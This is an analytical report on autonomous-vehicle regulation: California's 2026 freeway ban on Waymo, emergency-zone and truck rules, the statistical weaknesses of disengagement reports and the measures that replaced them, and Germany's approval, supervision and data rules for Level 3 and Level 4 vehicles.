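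The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down, and video of the encounter spread widely online.

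On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The order restricts both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the order became public only on 17 November, when the department described it in an email.

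The DMV's legal ground for the freeway ban was imminent hazard. A department spokesperson attributed the finding to "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers and equipment were present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, but the definition of imminent hazard concerns the likelihood of a severe injury and does not require one to have happened. A car at freeway speed among people on foot creates that likelihood. Three cars also entered the same closure months after Waymo said it had improved the software, so the fault is probably common to the fleet.

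Waymo has also cited its overall record, including an 82 percent reduction in crashes that cause injury compared with human drivers. Even if that figure is right, the DMV evidently did not think it excused a specific and recurring danger. The phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves open whether a good average record can offset such a danger, and the order partly settles that question.

Waymo did not publicly contest the order. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the California DMV has no authority, and continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Its taxis still run on ordinary streets.

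To return to California's freeways, the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. As of 18 November, the ban was still in force, and the DMV had given no date for a decision.

This narrower power let officials remove the cars from the roads where they had failed without closing the whole service, which probably made it easier to act before anyone was hurt. But a restriction limits exposure to a fault, and someone still has to judge correctly whether the company has fixed it. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after the May incidents and Waymo had taken corrective action, yet the incursions recurred within about three months of the return to freeways.

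### Emergency zones

San Francisco's fire officials had complained for years that driverless cars stopped in front of fire engines or drove into emergency scenes, and that nobody there could make them leave. Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor approved in September 2024, addressed this complaint. It also introduced the police notices.

Under California's rules, an emergency official can close an area to a company's driverless cars by sending the company a message that identifies the area by street address, intersection or coordinates. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave the area or stay out of it. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to leave. The area stays closed for as long as the official specifies. The DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars do not comply with the order.

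Companies must also staff a telephone line for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds, and each car needs a device that lets someone nearby talk to the remote staff. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. These requirements took effect in July 2026 for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

Cities still cannot decide whether robotaxis may operate on their streets, but they can now clear a few blocks of robotaxis for a few hours. This meets the fire departments' most urgent need and leaves the state in charge of permits. Some of the equipment requirements may be open to challenge. Covington suggests that requiring a two-way voice device and an indicator showing when the system is driving could intrude on vehicle design, which federal law largely reserves to NHTSA.

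### Trucks and the Teamsters

The most contested part of the 2026 rules was opening the roads to heavy driverless vehicles. A driverless truck may run only on specified routes that are legal for its size and weight. It must keep off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres. The DMV still excludes household movers, oversize loads and tankers that carry bulk liquids. Driverless trucks must stop at the highway patrol's weigh stations, as other trucks do.

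A company can drive most of the required million miles outside California. At each stage, it can count up to 400,000 miles from other states towards the 500,000 if it gives California the same reports on them as on its California miles, so it needs to drive only 100,000 miles per stage in California. A company that already runs trucks in Texas could submit most of its evidence from there, including a record of failures that Texas never required it to file.

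The California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, vowed legal action against the rules, according to Covington. Driverless trucks would compete with the union's members for work, so it has reasons to object regardless of the safety evidence. Leading state and federal policymakers also promised to overturn or negate the rules. Unless one of these efforts succeeds, companies can apply for truck permits under the rules.

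## What did disengagement reports measure, and why did California drop them?

From 2014 until April 2026, every company that tested driverless cars on California's roads had to report its disengagements, which were, roughly, the times when a car stopped driving itself because something had gone wrong. The DMV published the reports once a year, and anyone could divide a company's disengagements by its miles to get a score. The scores did not work as a safety ranking, though it was tempting to use them as one. The DMV then replaced the reports with several narrower measures. The industry had urged the change, and the DMV based it partly on a wrong description of its own rule.

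### The definition

The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode when the technology had failed or when safe driving required the test driver to take control immediately. If nobody was in the driver's seat, a switch counted when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

Test drivers therefore had nothing to report when they took the wheel to park at the depot or because the ride was jerky. When the DMV adopted the definition, it wanted to make sure that companies were not "reporting each common or routine disengagement", a remark that Waymo (2016) quoted in its report for that year.

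Each report covered the year to 30 November and was due on 1 January. A new company's first report ran to 30 November of the year after the company received its permit, so the public could wait nearly two years for its figures.

For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver, who or what had started the disengagement, and a description of the cause. It also listed each car's autonomous miles month by month. The following entries come from Waymo's 2016 report, which used an earlier version of the form:

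| Month | Road | Type | Time to take control | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Street | Safe operation | Not applicable | Incorrect behaviour prediction of other traffic participants |
| March 2016 | Street | Failure detection | 1.7 seconds | Software discrepancy |
| June 2016 | Street | Safe operation | Not applicable | Recklessly behaving road user |

In the March entry, the car sounded an alarm and the driver took 1.7 seconds to respond, compared with an average of 0.9 seconds for Waymo's drivers that year. The entry does not show how fast the car was going, whether anyone was in its path, or what the software got wrong. The final version of the rule required enough detail for a non-technical person to understand the circumstances, and "software discrepancy", the most common cause in Waymo's report, gives far less than that. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*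 (2021) notes that nobody could work out the underlying cause of a failure from the DMV's data, though the companies' own logs would have made this possible.

### What the reports did not cover

The reports covered only testing on California's public roads. They excluded simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and any system below Level 3, such as Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the last set of reports.

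Commercial service was also exempt, which became the largest gap. Once a company had a deployment permit, it no longer had to report disengagements in the cars that ran under it, so the public learned less from these reports about the failures of the more successful companies. According to a 2024 bill, California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, the DMV neither collected nor reported data after a company moved to deployment. Permit holders logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, by then the only robotaxi company with a deployment permit, had driven 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

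### Who decided whether an event counted?

Each company decided which disengagements to report, and Waymo was unusually open about how it chose. Its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, which came to many thousands of disengagements a year. Waymo considered the vast majority routine and reported 124.

When the software detected a failure that might affect safety, it immediately handed control to the driver, and Waymo reported the event. Takeovers that the driver chose to make needed more judgement, because Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, so many were precautionary. To identify the ones that mattered for safety, Waymo's engineers replayed each takeover in a simulator they had built, to predict what the car and the people around it would have done if the driver had not intervened. They also varied the speeds, angles and timings slightly.

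This was a sensible way to apply a rule based on whether safe driving "requires" a takeover. But it made the official count depend on a private simulator. If the simulated pedestrians stepped back a little too quickly, some near misses would have looked harmless. A company with no simulator, or one with more cautious assumptions built into its simulator, could report far more disengagements for identical driving.

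Waymo's improvement that year shows how much the thresholds mattered. Its rate fell 75 percent, from 0.80 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.20. Nearly all of the fall came from failures detected by the software, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07. Waymo set the sensitivity of those checks itself. It may well have fixed many faults, but less sensitive checks would have produced the same drop, and the published figures cannot separate the two. Drivers' safety takeovers fell only from 0.16 to 0.13, a change small enough to be chance.

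### Did Waymo beat Cruise in 2019?

The figures for the year to November 2019 illustrate what can and cannot be concluded from the scores. The companies reported their miles and disengagements, and the rest of this table is calculated from those numbers.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
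| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 0.076 | About 13,200 | 0.062 to 0.091 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 | About 12,200 | 0.064 to 0.104 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 | About 95 | 8.9 to 12.5 |

Waymo's raw score was slightly better than Cruise's. But disengagements are rare and partly random, so the same car driving the same roads would produce a different count each year. If they happen independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, or about 10.5 for Waymo. A more exact calculation gives 95 percent intervals of 90 to 133 disengagements for Waymo and 53 to 86 for Cruise. Dividing these by the miles driven gives the intervals in the table, which overlap almost completely.

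A direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. Waymo drove 64 percent of the two companies' combined miles. If their true rates had been identical, Waymo's expected share of their 178 disengagements would have been 113, and it had 110. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Cruise's true rate could have been anywhere from about 20 percent lower than Waymo's to 46 percent higher. Each company would have needed to drive about 17 million miles for there to be an even chance of detecting a real difference as small as the reported one.

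Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because disengagements tend to cluster and the Poisson calculation does not account for the uncertainty this adds. For instance, a bad software release might affect a whole fleet for a week.

Aurora's rate was about 140 times Waymo's, and chance cannot explain that. Aurora may have had a less mature system, driven on harder roads or counted more strictly, but the rate does not show which. Rates varied even more across the industry. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) examined 621 reports from 2014 to 2018 and found rates from one takeover in 5,000 miles to three in every mile, a 15,000-fold range. Some of that range must reflect real differences in ability. But a car that needs help three times a mile is barely driving itself, so some companies were probably also counting takeovers that others left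 out.

### Easier roads and later takeovers

A company could lower its disengagement rate by driving on easier roads, even if its car got no better. Suppose a system disengages once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 1,000 miles downtown. If it drives 100,000 miles, half of them downtown, it will have about 55 disengagements. If only a tenth of the miles are downtown, the same software will have about 19, a drop of nearly two thirds.

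Readers could not correct for this because companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove. Waymo's 2016 report, for example, lists 112 disengagements on streets and 12 on highways. Without the miles driven on each, readers cannot tell which type of road had the higher rate of disengagements.

Waymo and Cruise had nearly the same disengagement rate in 2019, but their crash rates were very different. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) calculated from the companies' crash reports that Waymo reported 15 crashes per million test miles from 2015 to 2019, while Cruise reported 67. The roads may explain the difference. Waymo did most of its testing in and around suburban Mountain View, while Cruise tested in San Francisco, where traffic is much heavier. The crash rates do not prove that Cruise's system was worse, because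 test drivers were intervening in both fleets and the other driver was often at fault.

The other way to improve the score was to take over later, which gave a company that cared about its score a reason to make its testing more dangerous. If a car hesitates behind a double-parked van and a cautious test driver grabs the wheel, the company has to decide whether safety required it. If the driver waits two more seconds, the car will often go around the van on its own, and there is no disengagement. Over a year, waiting lowers the count, but occasionally the car will fail to handle the situation and the driver will have too little time left to prevent a crash. If the car hits something before anyone takes over, the crash does not add to the disengagement count.

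### What researchers found

Several researchers used the reports to estimate how often a disengagement ends in a crash, and Song and colleagues summarise the main results. Favarò and colleagues analysed data from 2014 to 2017 and found one crash for every 178 disengagements. Banerjee and colleagues used data from 2014 to 2016 and found that 0.8 percent of disengagements, or one in 125, ended in a crash.

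These numbers could mean that most disengagements were harmless or that test drivers were good at preventing crashes. A company that wants to remove the driver needs to know which explanation is right, but the data do not show it.

Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself beforehand. They turned each written account into an ordered list of events, such as the car stopping, the driver taking over and the collision, and grouped similar lists with methods that biologists use to compare genes. A disengagement appeared in only 24 percent of the crashes, and Banerjee and colleagues had found 23 percent in the earlier data. In the most typical pattern, the automated car stopped and another vehicle then hit it. Rear-end collisions made up 62 percent of the crashes.

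So about three quarters of the crashes involved no disengagement. A car that brakes abruptly and gets hit from behind may be driving badly even though its system has neither failed nor handed over control. For a measure that people used as a proxy for safety, missing such crashes is a more serious defect than the statistical noise.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared 42 automated-vehicle crashes with national data and claimed that the cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers per mile, but that range is too wide to tell us much about the cars. Song and colleagues point out that no true comparison is possible while human operators keep intervening.

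The reports were more useful on the causes of disengagements, though the rule limited their value here too. The DMV set no fixed categories for causes, so each research team made up its own. According to Song and colleagues, Boggs and colleagues attributed 89 percent of the disengagements they studied to the system itself, with 35 percent due to planning, 26 to hardware and software, 21 to perception and 7 to control. These shares rest on the companies' own brief descriptions. According to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a machine-learning analysis of the reports, the study that found one crash per 178 disengagements also criticised the regulation because its wording and structure made the data less clear and less useful.

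### Did companies game the reports?

There is good evidence that companies applied the definition differently. Waymo described in print how it filtered its disengagements, and the differences between companies' rates are hard to explain otherwise. The DMV also knew of the problem. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules on driverless cars records that AAA motoring clubs urged the department to give companies more direction so that they would report disengagements more specifically and consistently.

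Companies could count disengagements inconsistently without being dishonest, however. The stronger allegation is that they chose easy roads or told drivers to hold back from taking over so that they could report fewer disengagements. This remains an inference from their incentive to do so. Waymo said its aim in testing was to gather data safely, not to minimise disengagements. That is the company's own account, but its engineers could use each disengagement to find something to fix.

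By June 2026 the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers, according to the California State Assembly, and neither case was about a disengagement report. It acted against Cruise over how the company had presented a crash, and against the Chinese company Pony.ai after one of its cars hit a road divider. The absence of cases over disengagement reports is weak evidence that the reports were honest, because the reporting rule did not require companies to hand over the logs that would have exposed a false count.

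### The case for the reports

For most of the years they were published, the disengagement reports and California's crash reports were almost the only public record of how driverless cars were performing. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog called the disengagement reports "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. When California was preparing to allow cars without drivers, Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used the 2017 reports from 20 companies to argue that cars that still needed people to take over were not ready to operate without them.

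That was a fair use of the data, because a bad score was more informative than a good one. If a company's test drivers had to take over every hundred miles, the company needed to explain why before it removed them, even if the reason was that it counted disengagements strictly. A good score was weaker evidence, because it could reflect easy roads or a simulator that excused too many disengagements.

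The reports also showed how much testing took place and who did it. In the last reporting year, nearly half of the 9 million test miles were driverless. Researchers could also follow a company over time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* found that the best rate in the industry fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. According to the paper, setting a regulatory maximum tied to how often human drivers crash looked feasible at first sight. But it also noted that the records omitted road types and that the technology changed from year to year and even within a year.

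Individual entries could be valuable too. Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016 included 51 software discrepancies, 30 unwanted manoeuvres and 20 errors of perception. Only two involved construction zones, the problem that got Waymo barred from California's freeways ten years later. A single disengagement can also reveal a fault in a whole fleet. In the Pony.ai crash of October 2021, a tiny rounding discrepancy caused a diagnostic check to treat the car's position as wrong. The driving system shut off and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. That event would have counted the same in an annual total as a harmless sensor warning.

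### How the DMV came to drop them

As late as April 2025, the DMV planned to make more use of disengagements. Its proposal that month would have required a company applying to test without a driver to report the past year's disengagements, everything that contributed to each one and what the company had done about it, according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). Truck companies that wanted credit for miles driven in other states would have had to supply the same information for those miles.

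The industry was united against the DMV's proposal. Companies argued that disengagements were the available measure least connected to safety, because drivers so often took over for discretionary or routine reasons. They asked the DMV to count system failures instead. The DMV agreed and rewrote its proposal. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* adopts the companies' argument that disengagement reporting produced too many reports on routine events and was burdensome. The final rules abolished disengagement reports.

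The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also described the old rule as requiring companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

That description is wrong, because the old rule covered only failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. The DMV chose those words to exclude routine takeovers, so Waymo left thousands of them out of its report. Perhaps the DMV was describing what some companies did, since a few evidently reported much more than the law required. But if over-reporting was the problem, the DMV could have explained the definition better or enforced it.

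The DMV was justified in replacing the reports because the disengagement count depended on each company's private judgement, did not allow fair comparisons, missed most crashes and stopped when commercial service began. These were better grounds than the ones the DMV gave. Its explanation relies on comments from the industry, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, and cites no analysis of the data the DMV had collected for more than a decade.

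### The replacements

The DMV now collects five kinds of data in place of disengagements, along with crash reports in the federal format.

| Measure | What the company reports | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Cars with a driver, in testing and deployment |
| Immobilisations | An empty car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless cars, in testing and deployment |
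| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | Distance in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |
| Notices of noncompliance | Police notices of alleged traffic violations | Any car that was driving itself |

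The biggest gain is that companies keep reporting most of these measures after they start commercial service. Test data also arrives sooner, because companies submit it monthly instead of annually. A testing company with no failures in a month must report that too.

#### System failures

Of the new measures, the system failure report is the closest to the old disengagement report. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving for a sustained period, including cases where performance is only degraded. The company reports the time, coordinates and cause of each failure, choosing the cause from set categories such as software, hardware, weather and construction. The DMV can then demand sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before the failure.

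The rule also requires companies to report every qualifying failure, so they can no longer leave one out because the car got through safely in a simulation.

Companies still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose every component works as designed, but the car misjudges a cyclist and the test driver brakes. The old rule covered that takeover if safety required it. Under the new one, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The new rule refers to degraded performance and lists other road users' actions among the causes, which suggests that the DMV would disagree, but the text is not explicit. A narrow reading could exclude many takeovers that drivers make for safety, which accounted for roughly two thirds of Waymo's reported disengagements in 2016.

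#### Immobilisations

The disengagement reports did not cover commercial robotaxis that blocked streets, and the DMV had been learning of such incidents from social media and the news. When a car gets stuck, the company must now report how many minutes it was stopped, what the company tried before someone moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. The company must also report whether several of its cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other.

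The definition of an immobilisation may miss some long stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. Many of those stops might not qualify, because an immobilisation requires that someone retrieve or drive the car. A car that sits at a dark traffic light for ten minutes and then continues by itself appears not to count.

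#### Hard braking

The braking threshold is roughly half the acceleration of gravity, and the car must slow by about 7 miles per hour. The company reports what kind of object the system braked for, with "no recognized object" as one option. These reports should reveal cars that brake for nothing, a fault that disengagement reports could not capture because the system stays in control throughout. NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking in 2023, after several of its cars were hit from behind, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

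So this measure addresses the most common type of crash, which the old reports mostly missed. But the speed limit condition excludes slower roads, which weakens the measure considerably because robotaxis do much of their driving on slow city streets. Most of the crashes that Song and colleagues studied happened at intersections in San Francisco and two smaller cities. The DMV excluded slower roads because unexpected braking is less dangerous there and because it did not want reports of harmless caution. It also dropped a plan to make companies explain the cause of each braking event, which the companies had called too much work.

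#### Start dates and publication

The police notices came first, in July 2026. Companies had to start reporting failures, immobilisations, miles and braking 120 days after the rules took effect, which was late August 2026 if the period ran from the rules' adoption on 28 April. The last disengagement reports covered testing up to 30 November 2025, so there appear to be almost nine months for which companies didn't have to routinely report test failures or test miles. The old and new reports also measure different things, so comparing them won't show whether the cars improved between 2025 and 2027.

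It is less certain how much of the new data the public will see. The testing rules do not require the DMV to publish any of it. Companies also submit a version with confidential business information removed, which the DMV may have to release in response to a public records request. The old reporting rule did not require publication either, but the DMV put the reports online every year. It could do the same with the monthly data. Until it does, outsiders will have to request the data.

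## What does Germany require of a driverless car?

Germany passed an act in 2017 covering Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away from the road for a while, and another in 2021 covering Level 4 vehicles, which need no driver. Under the 2021 act, officials must approve both the vehicle and the streets where it will run. In late April 2026, almost four years after the detailed rules took effect, no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit.

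### The 2017 act

The first act took effect on 21 June 2017, according to the BMV, Germany's transport ministry. It amended the Road Traffic Act (current text in Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). A driver may let a Level 3 system drive as long as they use it as intended, so they may not use a system designed for motorways on a country road. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver.

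While the system drives, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls. They must take over without delay if the system asks them to. They must also take over if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. This duty is hard to apply to a driver who is lawfully reading email. They would hear an alarm but might not notice that it had started to snow, and a court would have to decide whether they should have.

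To help settle such disputes, the car records the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, and whenever the system asks the driver to take over, according to the motoring club ADAC's *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019). If a car crashes two seconds after such a request, the record shows whether the driver had taken control. Two years after the act, ADAC noted that the rules still did not specify where the data should be stored or how people entitled to the data could get it.

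Germany mostly kept its existing liability rules, which the parliament's research service describes in *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries and damage regardless of fault, and a software failure is normally no defence. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they took proper care. For crashes involving automated driving, the law doubles the cap on compensation for injuries to €10 million.

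This works well for victims, who can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without proving what the software did. The insurer has a harder task, because to recover the money from the manufacturer it must prove a defect, often with limited access to the system's data. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and should make proof easier in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

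For several years nobody could use the 2017 act, because it covered only systems that met international rules or had EU type approval. In 2019 the government told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that no cars with such systems were registered in Germany. The first UN regulation for a Level 3 system, which covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h, took effect in January 2021.

### The ethics commission

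A government ethics commission on automated driving reported in June 2017, too late to shape the first act. Its findings influenced the crash rules in the second act, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany*. Those rules require a Level 4 system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life above everything else. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age, sex or physical condition.

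Under the 2022 ordinance, which contains the technical detail, the vehicle also must not put its passengers' lives ahead of other people's. A manufacturer therefore can't sell a car that endangers pedestrians to protect its buyer. The act has no rule on whether a car may endanger one person to spare three. Such choices will be very rare, so this gap probably matters less than the ordinary requirements for braking and keeping a distance.

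### Three approvals

The second act took effect on 28 July 2021 and the ordinance a year later. The BMV called the act an interim solution until international rules were in place, and it wanted driverless vehicles in regular operation by 2022. The government argued in its explanation of the ordinance to the upper house, the Bundesrat (2022), that further waiting would endanger Germany's leading position.

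A driverless vehicle needs three approvals, which the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport set out in *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024).

| Approval | Who applies | Who decides | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | The manufacturer | The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely |
| Operating area | The keeper | A state authority, or the federal motorway company on its own roads | Whether it can do so on these particular roads |
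| Registration | The keeper | The registration office | Whether the vehicle has both approvals and insurance |

#### The vehicle

The manufacturer gives the KBA documents that include an operating manual, a safety concept, a cybersecurity concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The safety concept must identify dangerous situations and explain how the vehicle deals with them. The KBA, or an expert body it appoints, then tests the vehicle in real traffic, on a test track and in simulation, whereas California's DMV only reviews a company's evidence. Testers may deliberately cause faults or take the vehicle outside its intended area.

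The tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than a human-driven one. This standard is clearer than California's "unreasonable risk", although it also does not specify which human drivers to compare with.

Some of the criteria in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) are very exact. When another car cuts in, for example, the vehicle must avoid a collision if it has enough time to brake. The minimum time is

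closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration) + reaction time + half the time the brakes take to reach full force.

Suppose a driverless car is closing on another car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The ordinance assumes that an ordinary driverless car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, reacts in 0.1 seconds and reaches full braking in 0.3 seconds. The minimum time needed to avoid a collision is therefore 1.16 + 0.10 + 0.15, or 1.41 seconds. A shuttle with standing passengers can't brake that hard without throwing them over. At its assumed 2.4 metres per second squared, the minimum is 3.05 seconds. If the other car leaves less time than that, the shuttle must still brake to soften the impact.

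Once the KBA has granted a permit, it must approve any change to the vehicle before the manufacturer puts that change into use. California requires no new approval for most software updates. The German rule ensures that the vehicle on the road is the one officials examined, but it could delay an urgent repair.

The KBA can demand access to the software and algorithms, and it can suspend a permit while it investigates. It must revoke the permit if, among other things, it cannot rule out danger to life or limb. No vehicle on a public road could pass that test if it were applied literally, so the KBA will have to interpret it sensibly. Filing an appeal does not allow the vehicle to stay on the road while the appeal is pending.

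The act now also accepts certain EU type approvals in place of the KBA's national permit. The vehicle still needs an approved operating area.

#### The area and registration

The keeper, such as a city bus company, draws the proposed operating area on a digital map and describes the service. The authority checks whether the roads suit the vehicle and consults the municipality. The service must not put people at significantly greater risk than ordinary local traffic does. The authority may approve an area for several identical vehicles at once, and it may ban passengers for an initial period.

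This gives local officials more say than they have in California, where cities cannot decide whether robotaxis may operate. It also means decisions could vary from state to state. In 2021 the Bundesrat, which represents the states, proposed deleting the words that gave this decision to state authorities, according to a Deutscher Bundestag paper. The words stayed in the act. In 2024 the ministry published guidance meant to make the decisions more uniform.

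Registration is mostly a formality, but the vehicle's papers record that it may drive itself only in the approved area. A company that carries passengers for money also needs a passenger transport permit.

### Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor

The act divides a human driver's responsibilities among three parties. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking throughout its life and provide a secure radio link. It must also declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements, offer training to the people who run the vehicle and tell the authorities immediately if it discovers tampering.

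The keeper must maintain the vehicle and store its data. Every day, before the vehicle goes into service, someone must take it on a test drive and then check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors, among other things. It must also have a full inspection every 90 days.

The keeper must also act as the technical supervisor or appoint someone else to do so. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle or approve manoeuvres. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, the supervisor is not a substitute driver and does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle must alert the supervisor when it needs help.

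A supervisor needs an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer and a licence for the class of vehicle supervised. Assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the vehicle trade may help. Supervisors are liable only if they were at fault, and fault is not presumed, as it is for drivers. The vehicle's keeper must insure them.

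The government estimated in its bill, as printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, that compliance would cost commercial keepers €10.5 million a year and manufacturers €300,000.

### A shuttle behind a parked van

Suppose a shuttle without a steering wheel is carrying six passengers through an approved part of a town. A delivery van blocks the lane, and the shuttle could pass it only by crossing a solid white line. The law then requires the following steps.

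1. The shuttle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it stops in the safest place it can reach and switches on its hazard lights. The act calls this a minimal risk condition.
2. It alerts the supervisor, proposes a way past the van and sends enough data to judge the proposal.
3. The supervisor contacts the passengers immediately. They also have to find out why the shuttle stopped and whether it needed to, and document the result.
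4. If the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic, the supervisor approves it. They do not steer.
5. The shuttle checks the manoeuvre again. If a cyclist has appeared in the other lane, it must refuse and stay where it is.
6. The shuttle stores the event, including the time of the approval, its position and speed, its software version and the delay on the radio link.

If the stopped shuttle endangers traffic, the supervisor must have it removed at once and use the stored data to investigate afterwards. If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the shuttle manually until the defect is fixed. They may do this by remote control if the shuttle moves at walking pace and they stay within six metres of it.

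In this example, neither the supervisor nor the shuttle can authorise a dangerous manoeuvre alone. The passengers and the traffic behind them therefore have to wait while a person assesses a problem that a bus driver would solve in seconds.

### What the keeper stores and who may see it

The act lists thirteen kinds of data:

- the vehicle's identification number, position, speed and acceleration;
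- when people used the vehicle and when its self-driving function went on or off;
- the number and times of approved manoeuvres, and any commands sent from outside;
- system monitoring data, including the software version, and the state of the safety systems, lights and power supply;
- weather and surroundings, and the quality of the data connection.

The keeper must store these data when the supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near-accidents, when the vehicle swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, and when operation is disrupted. BvD (2021), an association of data protection officers, had warned that the draft could allow continuous storage, which could reveal a keeper's movements. It wanted an exhaustive list of occasions for storage.

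| Who may obtain data | What they may obtain | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The KBA | The stored data and the supervisor's name and qualifications | To monitor safe operation |
| The authority that approved the area | The same | To check that the area is suitable and the keeper meets the conditions |
| Universities, research institutes and certain public bodies | Non-personal data that the KBA chooses to share | Research and other public purposes related to traffic |
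| A person with a legal claim after an accident | The data needed for the claim | To pursue, settle or contest it |

The KBA and the area authority must delete the data when they no longer need them, and no later than three years after the vehicle stops operating.

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper generally sends data only when an authority asks for it, whereas California's companies report failures, immobilisations and mileage to the DMV every month. The German ordinance mentions "certain situations" in which a vehicle must transmit data directly to an authority, but that passage does not list them.

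Each system records things that the other would miss. The blocked shuttle would produce a detailed record in Germany, but it probably would not count as an immobilisation in California, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. Germany also requires a record of near-accidents, which California's new reports do not cover as such. But the KBA has to know what to ask for. It gets no regular figures that would reveal a fleet stopping in traffic slightly more often each month, and the public gets no figures.

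A submission on the 2021 bill, published by the Bundestag, proposed a compromise in which a sample of vehicles would continuously send data to a neutral trustee. The trustee would anonymise the data and pass them to authorised bodies. This is a better design than access on request alone, because it would have let regulators spot trends without creating a public score for companies to optimise.

Test vehicles come under separate rules. The applicant must plan to supply non-personal data, including how often the self-driving function was switched on and off, a measure similar to California's old disengagement count. The KBA may collect these data to inform future regulation but does not have to publish them.

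### Approvals and fleets

The KBA told the Bundestag's research service in April 2026 that it had approved two Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system approved under the UN regulation. It was limited to 60 km/h at first, but since 2025 it has been allowed to drive at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand motorway lane behind another vehicle. BMW's system followed in 2024, with a limit of 60 km/h. Each system added about €6,000 to the price of a car. Nobody has published how many cars have one.

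In early 2026 both companies withdrew the option from their new models. BMW said customer demand did not justify the cost. Mercedes reportedly had similar reasons.

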